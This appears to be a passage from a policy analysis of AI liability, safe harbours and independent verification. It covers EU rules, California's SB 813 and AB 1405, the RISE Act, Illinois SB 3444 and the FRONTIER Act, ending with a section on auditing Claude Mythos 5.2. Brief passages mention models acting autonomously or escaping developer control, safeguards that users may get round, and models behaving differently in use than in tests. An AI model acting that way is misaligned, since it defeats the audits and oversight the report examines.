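The Commission has used a code of practice for general-purpose models until standards exist. Independent experts drafted it with comments from developers, civil society and others, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Developers who follow it write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, test the model against that level, and report the results and any serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. As with NIST's framework, much depends on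 the limits the developer chooses, but under the code a regulator can read the documents and object.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but doing so does not give it the formal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard. Developers outside the code must demonstrate compliance by other means. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account a developer's commitments under the code. The duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

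### Late standards and postponed duties

The standards for high-risk systems have taken much longer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards |
| April 2025 | Original deadline for the standards, which the two bodies miss |
| August 2026 | Original start for uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
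| August 2027 | Original start for AI in regulated products |
| December 2027 | Postponed start for uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| August 2028 | Postponed start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The committee's task was difficult because it had to agree on technical tests for matters such as fairness and human oversight, where there was little settled practice, and it started before the EU had finished writing the law. Standards bodies also work by consensus among national delegations, whose experts come largely from industry. That process suits AI less well than it suits products such as electrical plugs, which change slowly and have to fit together.

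The standards were supposed to be an optional way to comply, but companies complained that they could not prepare for the duties without them, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Under the amendments agreed in 2026, the duties start 16 months later than planned for stand-alone uses and a year later for regulated products.

A standard written this slowly can be out of date before anyone uses it. The Commission wrote the underlying requirements in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and requested the standards when AI agents were still mostly experiments. The basic design of the requirements will be more than six years old when the first of these duties apply in December 2027. Revising a harmonised standard takes another round of drafting, voting and review by the Commission. If the process stalls, the Commission can issue its own technical specifications, but it has been reluctant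 to displace the standards bodies.

The code of practice was quicker. Work began in autumn 2024, and the code was finished about two months after its May 2025 deadline. It was written for a few large developers and did not need the agreement of national standards bodies. The best tests for frontier AI may change several times a year, so this speed is a strong argument for using a code that a public authority can revise rather than a formal standard.

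### Injured people and the Product Liability Directive

Neither the presumption of conformity nor the code protects a developer from a claim for damages. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Illinois's Senate Bill 3444 would have let developers qualify for protection from damages claims by meeting EU requirements, but the EU itself offers no such protection.

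The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to their property and the loss of personal data files, but not for purely financial losses. The directive also excludes information itself, so courts will have to decide whether dangerous advice from a chatbot is a defect in the software or bad information.

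A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a developer breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective. Following the rules does not create the opposite presumption. The court considers the relevant safety requirements as one factor among others, and can still find a compliant product defective.

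The directive has one true compliance defence, which applies when obeying the law caused the defect. If a regulation required every medical chatbot to use a particular emergency script, and that script gave dangerous advice, the developer would have a defence because it could not lawfully have used a safer one. A developer that voluntarily followed a standard would ordinarily not have this defence, since it was free to do more.

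A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is much harder than showing that the firm followed normal practice. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997, under the previous directive, that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew or what others in its industry did. Member states may remove this defence for some products, or keep existing laws that do so.

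For software, the directive extends the relevant time past the day of release, for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which includes being able to supply updates. The manufacturer is also liable for a defect caused by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

Suppose a developer releases a home-help robot in 2028 that meets every harmonised standard. In 2029 researchers publish a simple way to make its software ignore people in its path. The developer can update the robot remotely but does nothing, because the standard does not yet test for the problem. A regulator may still have to presume that the robot complies with the requirements the standard covers. But if the robot then injures someone, the developer cannot defend itself by saying that nobody could have discovered the defect, because the researchers had already discovered it.

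## California's bill to certify AI models

In March 2025 Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, proposed giving AI developers a defence to damages claims if a private body had certified their model. The EU offers developers no such defence. Legislators removed it from McNerney's Senate Bill 813 before the bill became law on 9 September 2026. The enacted law creates a scheme for identifying competent AI auditors, but no company has to hire one.

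The idea came from Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored the bill. Fathom calls the certifiers independent verification organisations (IVOs), though they were "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" in the 2025 versions of the bill. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which a government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses competing groups of experts to check whether AI systems achieve them. Companies volunteer for these checks in return for a signal that customers trust and a clearer legal position.

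### How certification would have worked

Under the March 2025 version of the bill, any organisation could apply to California's attorney general to become a certifier. Applicants had to submit a plan for checking that developers had exercised "heightened care" and followed best practice before and after release. The plan had to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulative persuasion, models acting autonomously, and models being copied out of their developers' control.

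The plan also had to ensure that developers told the certifier about the risks they detected, any incidents and their responses. It had to specify how long a certificate lasted and how big an update would require a new one. For instance, a certifier might demand a new assessment after a developer retrained a model but not after a minor bug fix. If a model stopped meeting the requirements, the certifier had to withdraw the model's certificate.

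The attorney general would judge each plan by the applicant's staff, its methods and its independence from the AI industry. Designation would last three years, but the attorney general could revoke it earlier if the certifier had submitted a misleading plan, systematically departed from the plan or lost its independence. The attorney general could also revoke it if new technology had made the certifier's methods obsolete or if a model it had certified had caused significant harm.

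These were sensible powers, but the attorney general would have had little information to guide their use. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill provided no way to monitor certifiers beyond their annual reports and their audits of their own independence. The attorney general also could not modify a plan and had to designate at least one certifier.

The bill also set no safety outcomes, which were an important part of Fathom's approach. It required only that each plan ensure "acceptable mitigation of risk", so the certifiers would have decided both how safe a model had to be and whether it met that standard.

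### The case for the shield

A group of academics and civil society experts told the committee that AI changes too quickly and unpredictably for traditional agencies to regulate it well. They thought independent experts could write strong standards and revise them as the technology changed, while remaining accountable to elected officials. They also argued that legal clarity would help companies adopt AI.

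In Axios' *Bill spotlight*, Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman conceded that certified products would still be dangerous to some degree, but argued that the system would carry less risk than the industry standard. Developers would get protection from some lawsuits in exchange for taking more care than negligence law demands.

That bargain is less attractive to a careful developer than it seems. In the worked example at the start, courts always clear a developer that takes level 4 care, so a shield available only at level 4 saves it nothing except legal fees. The shield becomes valuable if courts often hold very careful developers liable by mistake, or if certifiers accept less care than a court would. Supporters were thinking of mistakes by courts, but the bill did little to prevent lax certification.

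Fathom also pointed to successful private standards, including American accounting rules, NIST's cybersecurity frameworks and LEED certificates for green buildings, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). These examples are good evidence that private or voluntary standards can spread widely, but weaker evidence for a liability shield, because someone injured in a LEED-certified building can still sue. Following NIST's frameworks does support a legal defence in some states, but that defence has not been shown to improve security.

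### The committee's objections

The March version protected everyone involved with a certified model, including the businesses that deployed it. The Senate Judiciary Committee imagined a developer that sells certified driving software to a company with a fleet of cars. The company notices serious safety problems but still puts the cars on public roads, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family cannot recover damages from the developer or the fleet company, because neither intended the death. The attorney general can revoke the certifier's designation, but that does not compensate anyone.

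McNerney's bill withheld protection only for intentional misconduct, and the committee thought this would discourage deployers from looking for dangers at all. A company that found a fault would create evidence that might later help to prove intent, so it could protect itself by not looking. By contrast, even Utah's data-breach law withholds its defence from a firm that ignored a known threat.

The committee also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards, as credit rating agencies had. Competition might have been limited at first, since Fathom, the bill's sponsor, estimated that only a handful of organisations had the necessary expertise. Fathom counted itself among them, so it stood to gain business from the bill.

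Three advocacy groups for children and technology users criticised the defence because it depended on whether the model had a certificate when the injury occurred. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in May and the certifier withdrew the certificate in July, somebody injured in June would have no claim, even if the developer had known about the flaw for weeks.

Legislators could have fixed some of these faults by protecting only developers and excluding dangers the developers knew about. The objection from the Consumer Attorneys of California would have been harder to answer. They argued that courts can already credit a developer for following a good standard. The shield would therefore matter most where the standards were inadequate, and in those cases it would take away the rights of people with good claims.

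Business groups opposed the bill too, although it offered their members near-immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that "heightened care" and "significant harm" were undefined, that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise, and that the bill kept industry out of the certifying bodies. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, wanted the state to use established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. A company may reasonably prefer ordinary negligence law to a new system whose requirements it cannot predict, especially if it suspects that a voluntary certificate will later become compulsory.

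### From a defence to a presumption

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. The presumption protected only developers, so the family in the committee's example could still have sued the fleet company. The amendments also required the attorney general to set minimum requirements for certifiers' plans and to write rules on certifiers' conflicts of interest. The committee then approved the bill by 10 votes to none.

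The presumption would have given developers very little protection because it was so easy to overcome. A plaintiff in a negligence case already has to produce evidence that the developer was careless, and that evidence would usually defeat the presumption. The presumption also applied only to whether the developer had taken care, so it would not have helped against a strict liability claim, whereas the original defence covered injury and property claims of every kind.

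The bill stalled later in 2025. Freedman told Axios that a refined version would follow in 2026, with a different type of legal protection, but the January 2026 version contained none. It would have created a state commission to designate the certifiers, now called IVOs. These would still have certified models and withdrawn certificates. TechNet fairly objected that this framework lacked "clear incentives", though it had also opposed the bill when it contained a very strong incentive.

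### Two tiers of standards

By June 2026 McNerney had redesigned the bill around public standards. A seven-member commission would write a "minimum compliance standard" for checking whether a system met California law and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond it. IVOs would specialise in the advanced standard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) called them "effectively super-auditors".

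The advanced standard came closer to Fathom's model than anything in the 2025 bill had. To meet it, a system would have to achieve "demonstrable outcomes" for safety and reliability, and the commission's criteria would have to consider whether the system's risk was appropriate given its purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the people it affected. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked that a standing body could update these standards, since technical requirements written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect.

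The Chamber of Commerce replied that seven people could not know enough to set standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advisory or binding, and whether the public would have the usual chance to comment on them. TechNet warned of conflicting state schemes, citing a bill in Ohio and a pilot in Connecticut.

At the committee's hearing in July, McNerney accepted an amendment under which an audit would be relevant to a lawsuit over harm but would not settle it. Legislators kept that clause but removed the commission and both tiers of standards before the final votes on 30 August. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the Senate agreed without opposition.

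| Version | Who chooses the certifiers | What they check | Effect on a damages claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Heightened care and best practice | Certificate defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Heightened care and best practice | Certificate creates a weak presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | State commission | Heightened care and best practice | No provision |
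| July 2026 | State commission | Whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The risks a system poses | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |

### What the enacted law provides

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no immunity, affirmative defence or presumption. Its main liability provision covers claims that a defendant caused harm by developing, modifying or using an AI system. If an auditor has audited the system under a standard identified through the law, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Under a separate provision, the law does not make a company liable solely for failing to comply with such a standard.

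This is the weakest form of safe harbour, and it largely confirms what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could do already. The clause refers to the fact of an audit, whatever its result, so claimants can presumably use it too. An audit that found a serious fault could considerably damage a developer that had not fixed it.

The clause also does not specify which audits count. Without the commission, no state body has to write a safety standard for AI models. The Government Operations Agency must "identify and consider" existing standards when it decides who can become an IVO, and a judge may have to decide whether those standards therefore count as identified under the law. The clause does not require the auditor to be an IVO either.

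The last rounds of drafting moved the law from outcomes towards process. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version defined an audit as an assessment of whether a system met the minimum safety, reliability or security requirements of state law. The enacted version defines it as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply. For example, California requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. An auditor might have tested whether the chatbot's replies were safe under the old definition, but under the new one can check that the company has a protocol and staff who follow it. IVOs must have expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, but the law does not require them to certify that any system is safe.

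IVOs can take payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the amount does not depend on the result. This removes the crudest conflict of interest, but a company still chooses its IVO and can switch to another next time. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises this practice. The company also need not disclose that another IVO reached a worse conclusion.

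The state will learn less about results than it would have under the 2025 bill, which required certifiers to report the combined results of their assessments and whether developers had made the changes the certifiers prescribed. IVOs now have to report only on their methods, governance and funding, and on changes to the information in their applications. The agency must have procedures for suspending an IVO that misrepresents its work or has a conflict of interest, but the bill no longer lists harm caused by a model the IVO approved as a ground for suspension. Researchers will therefore find it hard to tell whether assessed models cause fewer accidents than others.

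### Assembly Bill 1405

The companion law, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates AI auditors, whether or not they are IVOs. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on the same day. From 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct an audit of a company's controls for complying with California's AI laws must first register with the Government Operations Agency.

The full text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor must tell the agency which laws it audits under, what standards it applies and why its methods are reliable. After each audit it must give the client a signed report covering the results, any deficiencies and how to fix them, and anything it could not examine. It must keep the supporting evidence for ten years. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer it to the attorney general.

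Auditors may not assess systems they helped to build, or assign staff who had significant responsibility for the audited work at the client within the past year. An earlier version of the bill also banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but legislators weakened this rule, and the final law prohibits individuals only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join an AI company could therefore treat it leniently and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends. Accountants can follow their own professional rules on independence instead.

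| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Senate Bill 813 takes effect |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the agency to set requirements for IVOs and procedures for suspending them |
| At least 12 months after an IVO's designation | The IVO's first annual report |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the registry and the channel for reporting misconduct; ban on unregistered auditors begins |

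An IVO could therefore be working for a year before the registry opens. The cost may be substantial for a system that few companies have to use. The agency estimated that a 2025 version of the registry would cost $5m to $10m a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). However, the final law allows the agency to charge auditors fees.

### Why a developer might still seek an assessment

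The most immediate reason to seek certification is to win customers. The Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of businesses, consumers and public buyers might be enough of an incentive without legal protection. Companies already pay for security certificates such as ISO 27001 partly because their customers ask for them. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* quotes a participant who said, "The verification organization concept is essential to us," because it could help get AI tools into their workflow. This is the sponsor's account, but the demand is plausible in businesses such as hospitals and banks, which could face lawsuits if a tool failed.

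Business customers will mostly pay for assurance about risks to themselves. A bank wants to know whether a model will leak account details or give customers bad advice. It has much less reason to pay for evidence that the model will not help a stranger make a toxin.

California could create demand for IVO assessments through its own purchasing. It has recently required AI companies seeking state contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). Departments could ask these companies for an IVO's assessment, but neither new law requires it. The agency must state publicly that it does not endorse any AI system, which may make an assessment less persuasive to other buyers.

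Insurance is another possible incentive for developers, listed in Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. An insurer might charge less to cover a model that an IVO had examined. It would first need evidence that examined models led to fewer or smaller claims, and the reports the new law requires will not supply any.

Developers also have a reason to avoid an assessment, because a claimant could use its findings against them and the law no longer offers protection from liability in return. Careful developers could still benefit by showing a court that they had found and fixed their faults. Those with the most to hide would probably stay away, so a voluntary scheme may attract the developers that need it least.

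Later mandates are therefore likely to matter more than any of these voluntary incentives. Until July 2026 California had not enacted a requirement for independent AI audits, although legislators had included one in several bills and then removed it. Business groups had argued that the auditing profession barely existed and had no agreed standards. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who could audit and how. The two new laws provide part of that framework.

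The first mandate followed almost immediately, on 10 September, when Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A child harmed by a violation can sue, and under Senate Bill 813 the audit would not be a complete defence. Illinois now requires yearly audits of the largest frontier developers, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would make such developers hire licensed IVOs.

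Connecticut enacted a voluntary pilot in spring 2026 that still gives certified companies some legal benefit. Its consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates will help companies in court but not protect them completely, according to LawAI. If developers seek certificates in Connecticut but not in California, that would suggest even modest legal protection makes a difference. But the comparison will be difficult because the largest developers sell the same models in both states and could use one state's certificate to reassure customers in the other.

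## Immunity in return for published safety reports

California's legislators considered protecting developers if a private body had certified their models. Two other bills, Senator Cynthia Lummis's federal RISE Act and Illinois Senate Bill 3444, would have protected developers who published documents about their models, without requiring anyone to approve them. The RISE Act covered mistakes made by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, and the Illinois bill covered catastrophes. Neither became law. Illinois instead made safety frameworks and outside audits compulsory, and the FRONTIER Act, a leading federal bill, takes a similar approach.

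### The RISE Act

According to the *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), uncertainty about who is liable for AI errors is slowing the technology's adoption in fields such as medicine, law and finance. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for a product's errors when the product is used to serve a client by a "learned professional", meaning someone who holds a licence, owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgement. A doctor using a diagnostic tool would qualify, but the developer of a chatbot would have no immunity for its answer to a patient who consulted it directly.

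In return, the developer must publish two documents before releasing the product. The first is a model card, which describes the training data, the tests and their results, the intended uses, and the product's limitations and safeguards. The second is a model specification, which sets out how the developer intends the product to behave. It includes the hidden instructions the product receives before a conversation, any constitution or similar document used in training, and the guidance for people who rate the product's answers. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and the ways it tends to fail.

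Developers would have to disclose a lot. They could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. But no official would review the redactions or check that the model card was accurate. A judge would probably consider the redactions or the model card's accuracy only after somebody had been hurt and sued.

The bill requires a model card to be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's industry peers. That standard could rise without new legislation if leading developers published more, but it would achieve little if they all published vague cards. The bill also sets no minimum level of performance. A tool that misreads one scan in ten could qualify as easily as one that misreads one in a thousand, provided its card reports its error rate.

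### When a product departs from its specification

A product may fail to follow its specification. Suppose a medical tool's specification requires it to check a patient's allergies before recommending a drug. The tool skips the check, the doctor follows its recommendation, and the patient is badly hurt.

The RISE Act would generally not make the developer liable for this. Its immunity covers errors, and it defines an "error" as a false, misleading or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, or as a failure to do something the product represents itself as able to do. The broken promise would ordinarily help the patient's case, but here it helps bring the case within the immunity. Foreseeability has a similar effect, because negligence law usually makes developers pay for the harms they could have foreseen.

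The patient could still sue if the developer had been reckless or committed wilful misconduct, and could still bring state-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The patient might win on one of these grounds if the developer knew when it published the specification that the tool often skipped the allergy check. But the patient would need evidence of this, which is probably in the developer's internal test results.

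The bill gives a developer 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material way the product fails. If the developer discovers the allergy fault on 1 March, it has until 31 March to disclose it. A patient hurt on 20 March has no claim unless the developer was reckless. If the developer misses the deadline, a patient hurt on 10 April can sue only if the missing update caused the harm, for instance because the doctor would have read it and checked the allergies personally. If the developer publishes the update on time, it keeps its immunity even if it doesn't fix the fault, though continuing to sell a tool it knew to be very dangerous might count as recklessness.

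A developer would therefore have a strong reason to list every fault it could think of, as companies did when they wrote risk warnings to protect their forecasts. The bill requires the documentation to be "clear and conspicuous", which should help. But a doctor who receives a list of 200 possible faults may still overlook the one that matters.

There is a reasonable case for shifting some responsibility to professionals. They can often catch a tool's mistakes, they carry insurance, and they can choose a different product. A hospital that remains liable for its doctors' mistakes has good reason to buy accurate software, and the published documents would help it compare products. A patient could still sue a doctor who relied on the tool carelessly.

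The bill can leave patients uncompensated when their doctor was careful. If a tool misses a tumour that most radiologists would also have missed, the radiologist has probably not been negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient bears the loss. The bill might even prevent a hospital from enforcing a developer's contractual promise of a certain level of accuracy, because the immunity applies to "any claim arising under State law" for an error of this kind. Unlike the hospital, which agreed to buy the product, the patient may not have known that the doctor was using it.

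### Illinois Senate Bill 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which state senator Bill Cunningham filed in February, would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" caused by a frontier model, unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1bn of property damage, for example after somebody used a model to make a biological weapon. The bill covered models that cost more than $100m in computing power to train.

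To qualify for immunity, a developer had to publish a transparency report and a safety and security protocol, which is similar to a safety framework. A careless developer could have been immune if its model contributed to 110 deaths, but would have faced ordinary lawsuits if the model contributed to 90.

There is some reason to treat catastrophes separately, because liability deters a developer less if the harm would exceed everything it owns. But this supports adding regulation to liability, and the bill would instead have removed most of the liability in exchange for documents. The exception for recklessness would have been a weak substitute, because a developer that tested its model badly might not know enough about the danger to be reckless.

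A developer could also be "deemed" to have met the publication requirements if it agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements, or if it made an agreement with a federal agency that satisfied certain conditions. These routes would have spared developers from preparing similar documents for several governments. However, the official synopsis does not specify whether a developer that agreed to be bound by the European requirements would also have to comply with them. Several large developers had already signed the EU's code of practice, so they might have gained immunity in Illinois for a commitment they had made without that incentive.

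OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that its approach focused on serious harm from the most advanced systems, still let people and businesses in Illinois use them, and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, which fitted OpenAI's preference for national standards. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that a transparency law should hold developers accountable rather than excuse them from liability. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, saw no reason to reduce developers' existing liability.

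The critics had the better argument, partly because Illinois would have received little in return for immunity. California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and people in Illinois can read those too. The RISE Act at least offered immunity in exchange for material that developers often keep private, such as their instructions to raters.

### What Illinois enacted

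Illinois required disclosure rather than offering immunity in exchange for it. Senate Bill 315, which became law on 6 July 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to have safety frameworks and to undergo an outside audit every year. A duty to publish or to be audited does not protect a developer from a lawsuit unless the legislature adds a defence.

Later that month, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the bill went to committee on 23 July. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), provides for two kinds of outside review.

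| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50m and at least $1bn of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of AI spending over three years |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the developer's safeguards good enough? |
| Reviewer | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
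| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months, with extra reports if the risk changes |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the government at the same time |

The compliance auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework. The report must describe and explain any material departures and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists the people who worked on the audit, discloses any conflicts of interest and describes the methods and evidence used. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

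If a developer's framework requires three weeks of outside testing before each release and the developer allows only ten days, the auditor has to report this. If the framework had required only three days, the same ten days would pass. The developer can also change its framework, but must publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. Because a compliance audit checks the developer against its own promises, it gives the developer a reason to promise less.

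The July text partly corrects for this by directing a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) calls this rulemaking authority "narrow". The adequacy assessment is the more important correction for the biggest developers, because an IVO can conclude that three days of testing is too little.

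### What counts as adequate

The IVO must judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The July text defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

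This standard is unusually explicit, but a developer can meet it while taking too little care. Suppose that a model would bring $10bn of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $500bn catastrophe. The expected harm is $5bn, so the model passes. Even if spending another $100m on safeguards would halve the risk, preventing $2.5bn of expected harm, the standard would not require the developer to spend it. Negligence depends on whether further precautions would have been worth their cost, so a court could still find the developer careless. The benefits are also hard to estimate, and a developer could justify a great deal of risk by expecting its model to cure diseases.

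An IVO that finds a weakness must recommend corrective action. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The July text sets no specific penalty for rejecting the advice, but it allows regulations to make some corrective action compulsory. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend work on the model or its use.

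*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight will begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The July text requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but it does not expressly require developers to record their reasons for safety decisions when they make them. An assessor who arrives months later may have to rely on the developer's recollection, or on an explanation written after the results were known.

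### Licensed certifiers and their immunity

To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its assessments. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the plan is misleading, if the IVO's methods become obsolete, or if a model it verified fails to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. An IVO can keep its licence after such a failure if it had identified the problem and the developer ignored adequate advice. Fathom, which also sponsored California's bill, praises the July text for holding developers and IVOs to one public standard while letting IVOs compete to improve their methods.

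The threat of revocation gives IVOs a reason to be strict that credit rating agencies mostly lacked. But developers would still choose and pay their own IVOs, just as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies. The Under Secretary could catch a lenient IVO by ordering an extra assessment to check its findings. The July text bans payment that depends on the result of a compliance audit, but leaves the detailed rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary.

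The July text gives developers no immunity, but it gives IVOs broad immunity. If a catastrophic risk materialises in a model that a licensed IVO has assessed, nobody can sue the IVO except for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The claimant needs clear and convincing evidence, and cannot demand the IVO's internal documents until a judge has had a chance to dismiss the case. The definition of wilful misconduct comes from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other products used in public health emergencies, and even gross carelessness would not meet it. If an IVO deliberately approved a model it knew was unsafe, and the model then caused $5bn of property damage without injuring anyone, the owners could not recover anything from the IVO.

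The practical argument for this immunity is that an IVO would be tiny compared with the catastrophes it assesses. One lawsuit could bankrupt it, insurers might refuse to cover it, and too few firms might apply for licences. The rating agencies' refusal to accept liability in 2010 shows that this concern is realistic. Victims could also still sue the developer. But the July text goes further than it needs to, because Congress could protect an IVO that investigated reasonably while leaving a careless one liable for part of the harm.

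### Lawsuits and state law

Under the July text, a developer that passed both reviews could still face ordinary lawsuits. The text would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, which would probably have displaced Illinois's audits. But it preserves generally applicable state laws, including negligence law. A developer found negligent for skipping a test might argue that the jury had in effect imposed a new testing duty, but the exception for general laws is a good answer to that argument.

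The sponsors wanted a single national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier draft by the same two representatives, the Great American AI Act, which would have restricted state laws for three years. Opposition to such restrictions then grew. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate to let states go beyond federal rules, make independent audits compulsory and have the government set binding safety standards.

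Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. The bill still relies on IVOs and would let the government block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, so the bill has lost its leading Republican sponsor, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

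Some developers will have outside auditors before Congress decides, because companies promised to hire them in a voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration has set a deadline of 31 December.

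## Whether a developer's safety process can certify a model's behaviour

Outside auditors will soon examine the largest AI developers under Illinois law and the White House accord. A safe harbour would go further and let an auditor's findings weaken or defeat an injured person's claim, so it matters what an auditor can learn from a developer's safety process. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is a useful example because Anthropic and two outside bodies have published findings about it.

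A certifier examining Anthropic's work on this model could have certified that Anthropic took the steps it had promised, that those steps were adequate, or that the model would behave in use as it had in tests. A compliance audit under the FRONTIER Act would mainly cover whether Anthropic took the steps. A negligence case would usually depend on whether they were adequate, and the public mostly wants to know how the model will behave.

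### What Anthropic did before release

Anthropic publishes test results for each major model in a "system card". The card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, covered the tests in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It also covered cybersecurity skills and alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developer intends. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the card for Mythos 5.2 covers mostly the same topics.

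Anthropic offers the same model as Fable 5.2, for general use, and as Mythos 5.2, with more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A certifier would have to specify which safeguards its certificate covered, because the model could be safe enough with one set but not the other.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested the model before release, using the interface that software developers use and some information from Anthropic. It found that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it was unlikely to fully automate AI research. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text.

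| Step | What a certifier could confirm | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Which tasks the model attempted and how well it did | Whether better tests would have revealed more ability |
| Behaviour tests | How often the model misbehaved in the test scenarios | Whether it behaves the same way in use |
| Safeguards | Which filters and access limits Anthropic had in place | Whether users will find ways around them |
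| Risk report | What Anthropic concluded and on what evidence | Whether the evidence justifies the conclusion |
| Outside testing | How much access the testers had and what they reported | What they would have found with more access |

### Checking the record

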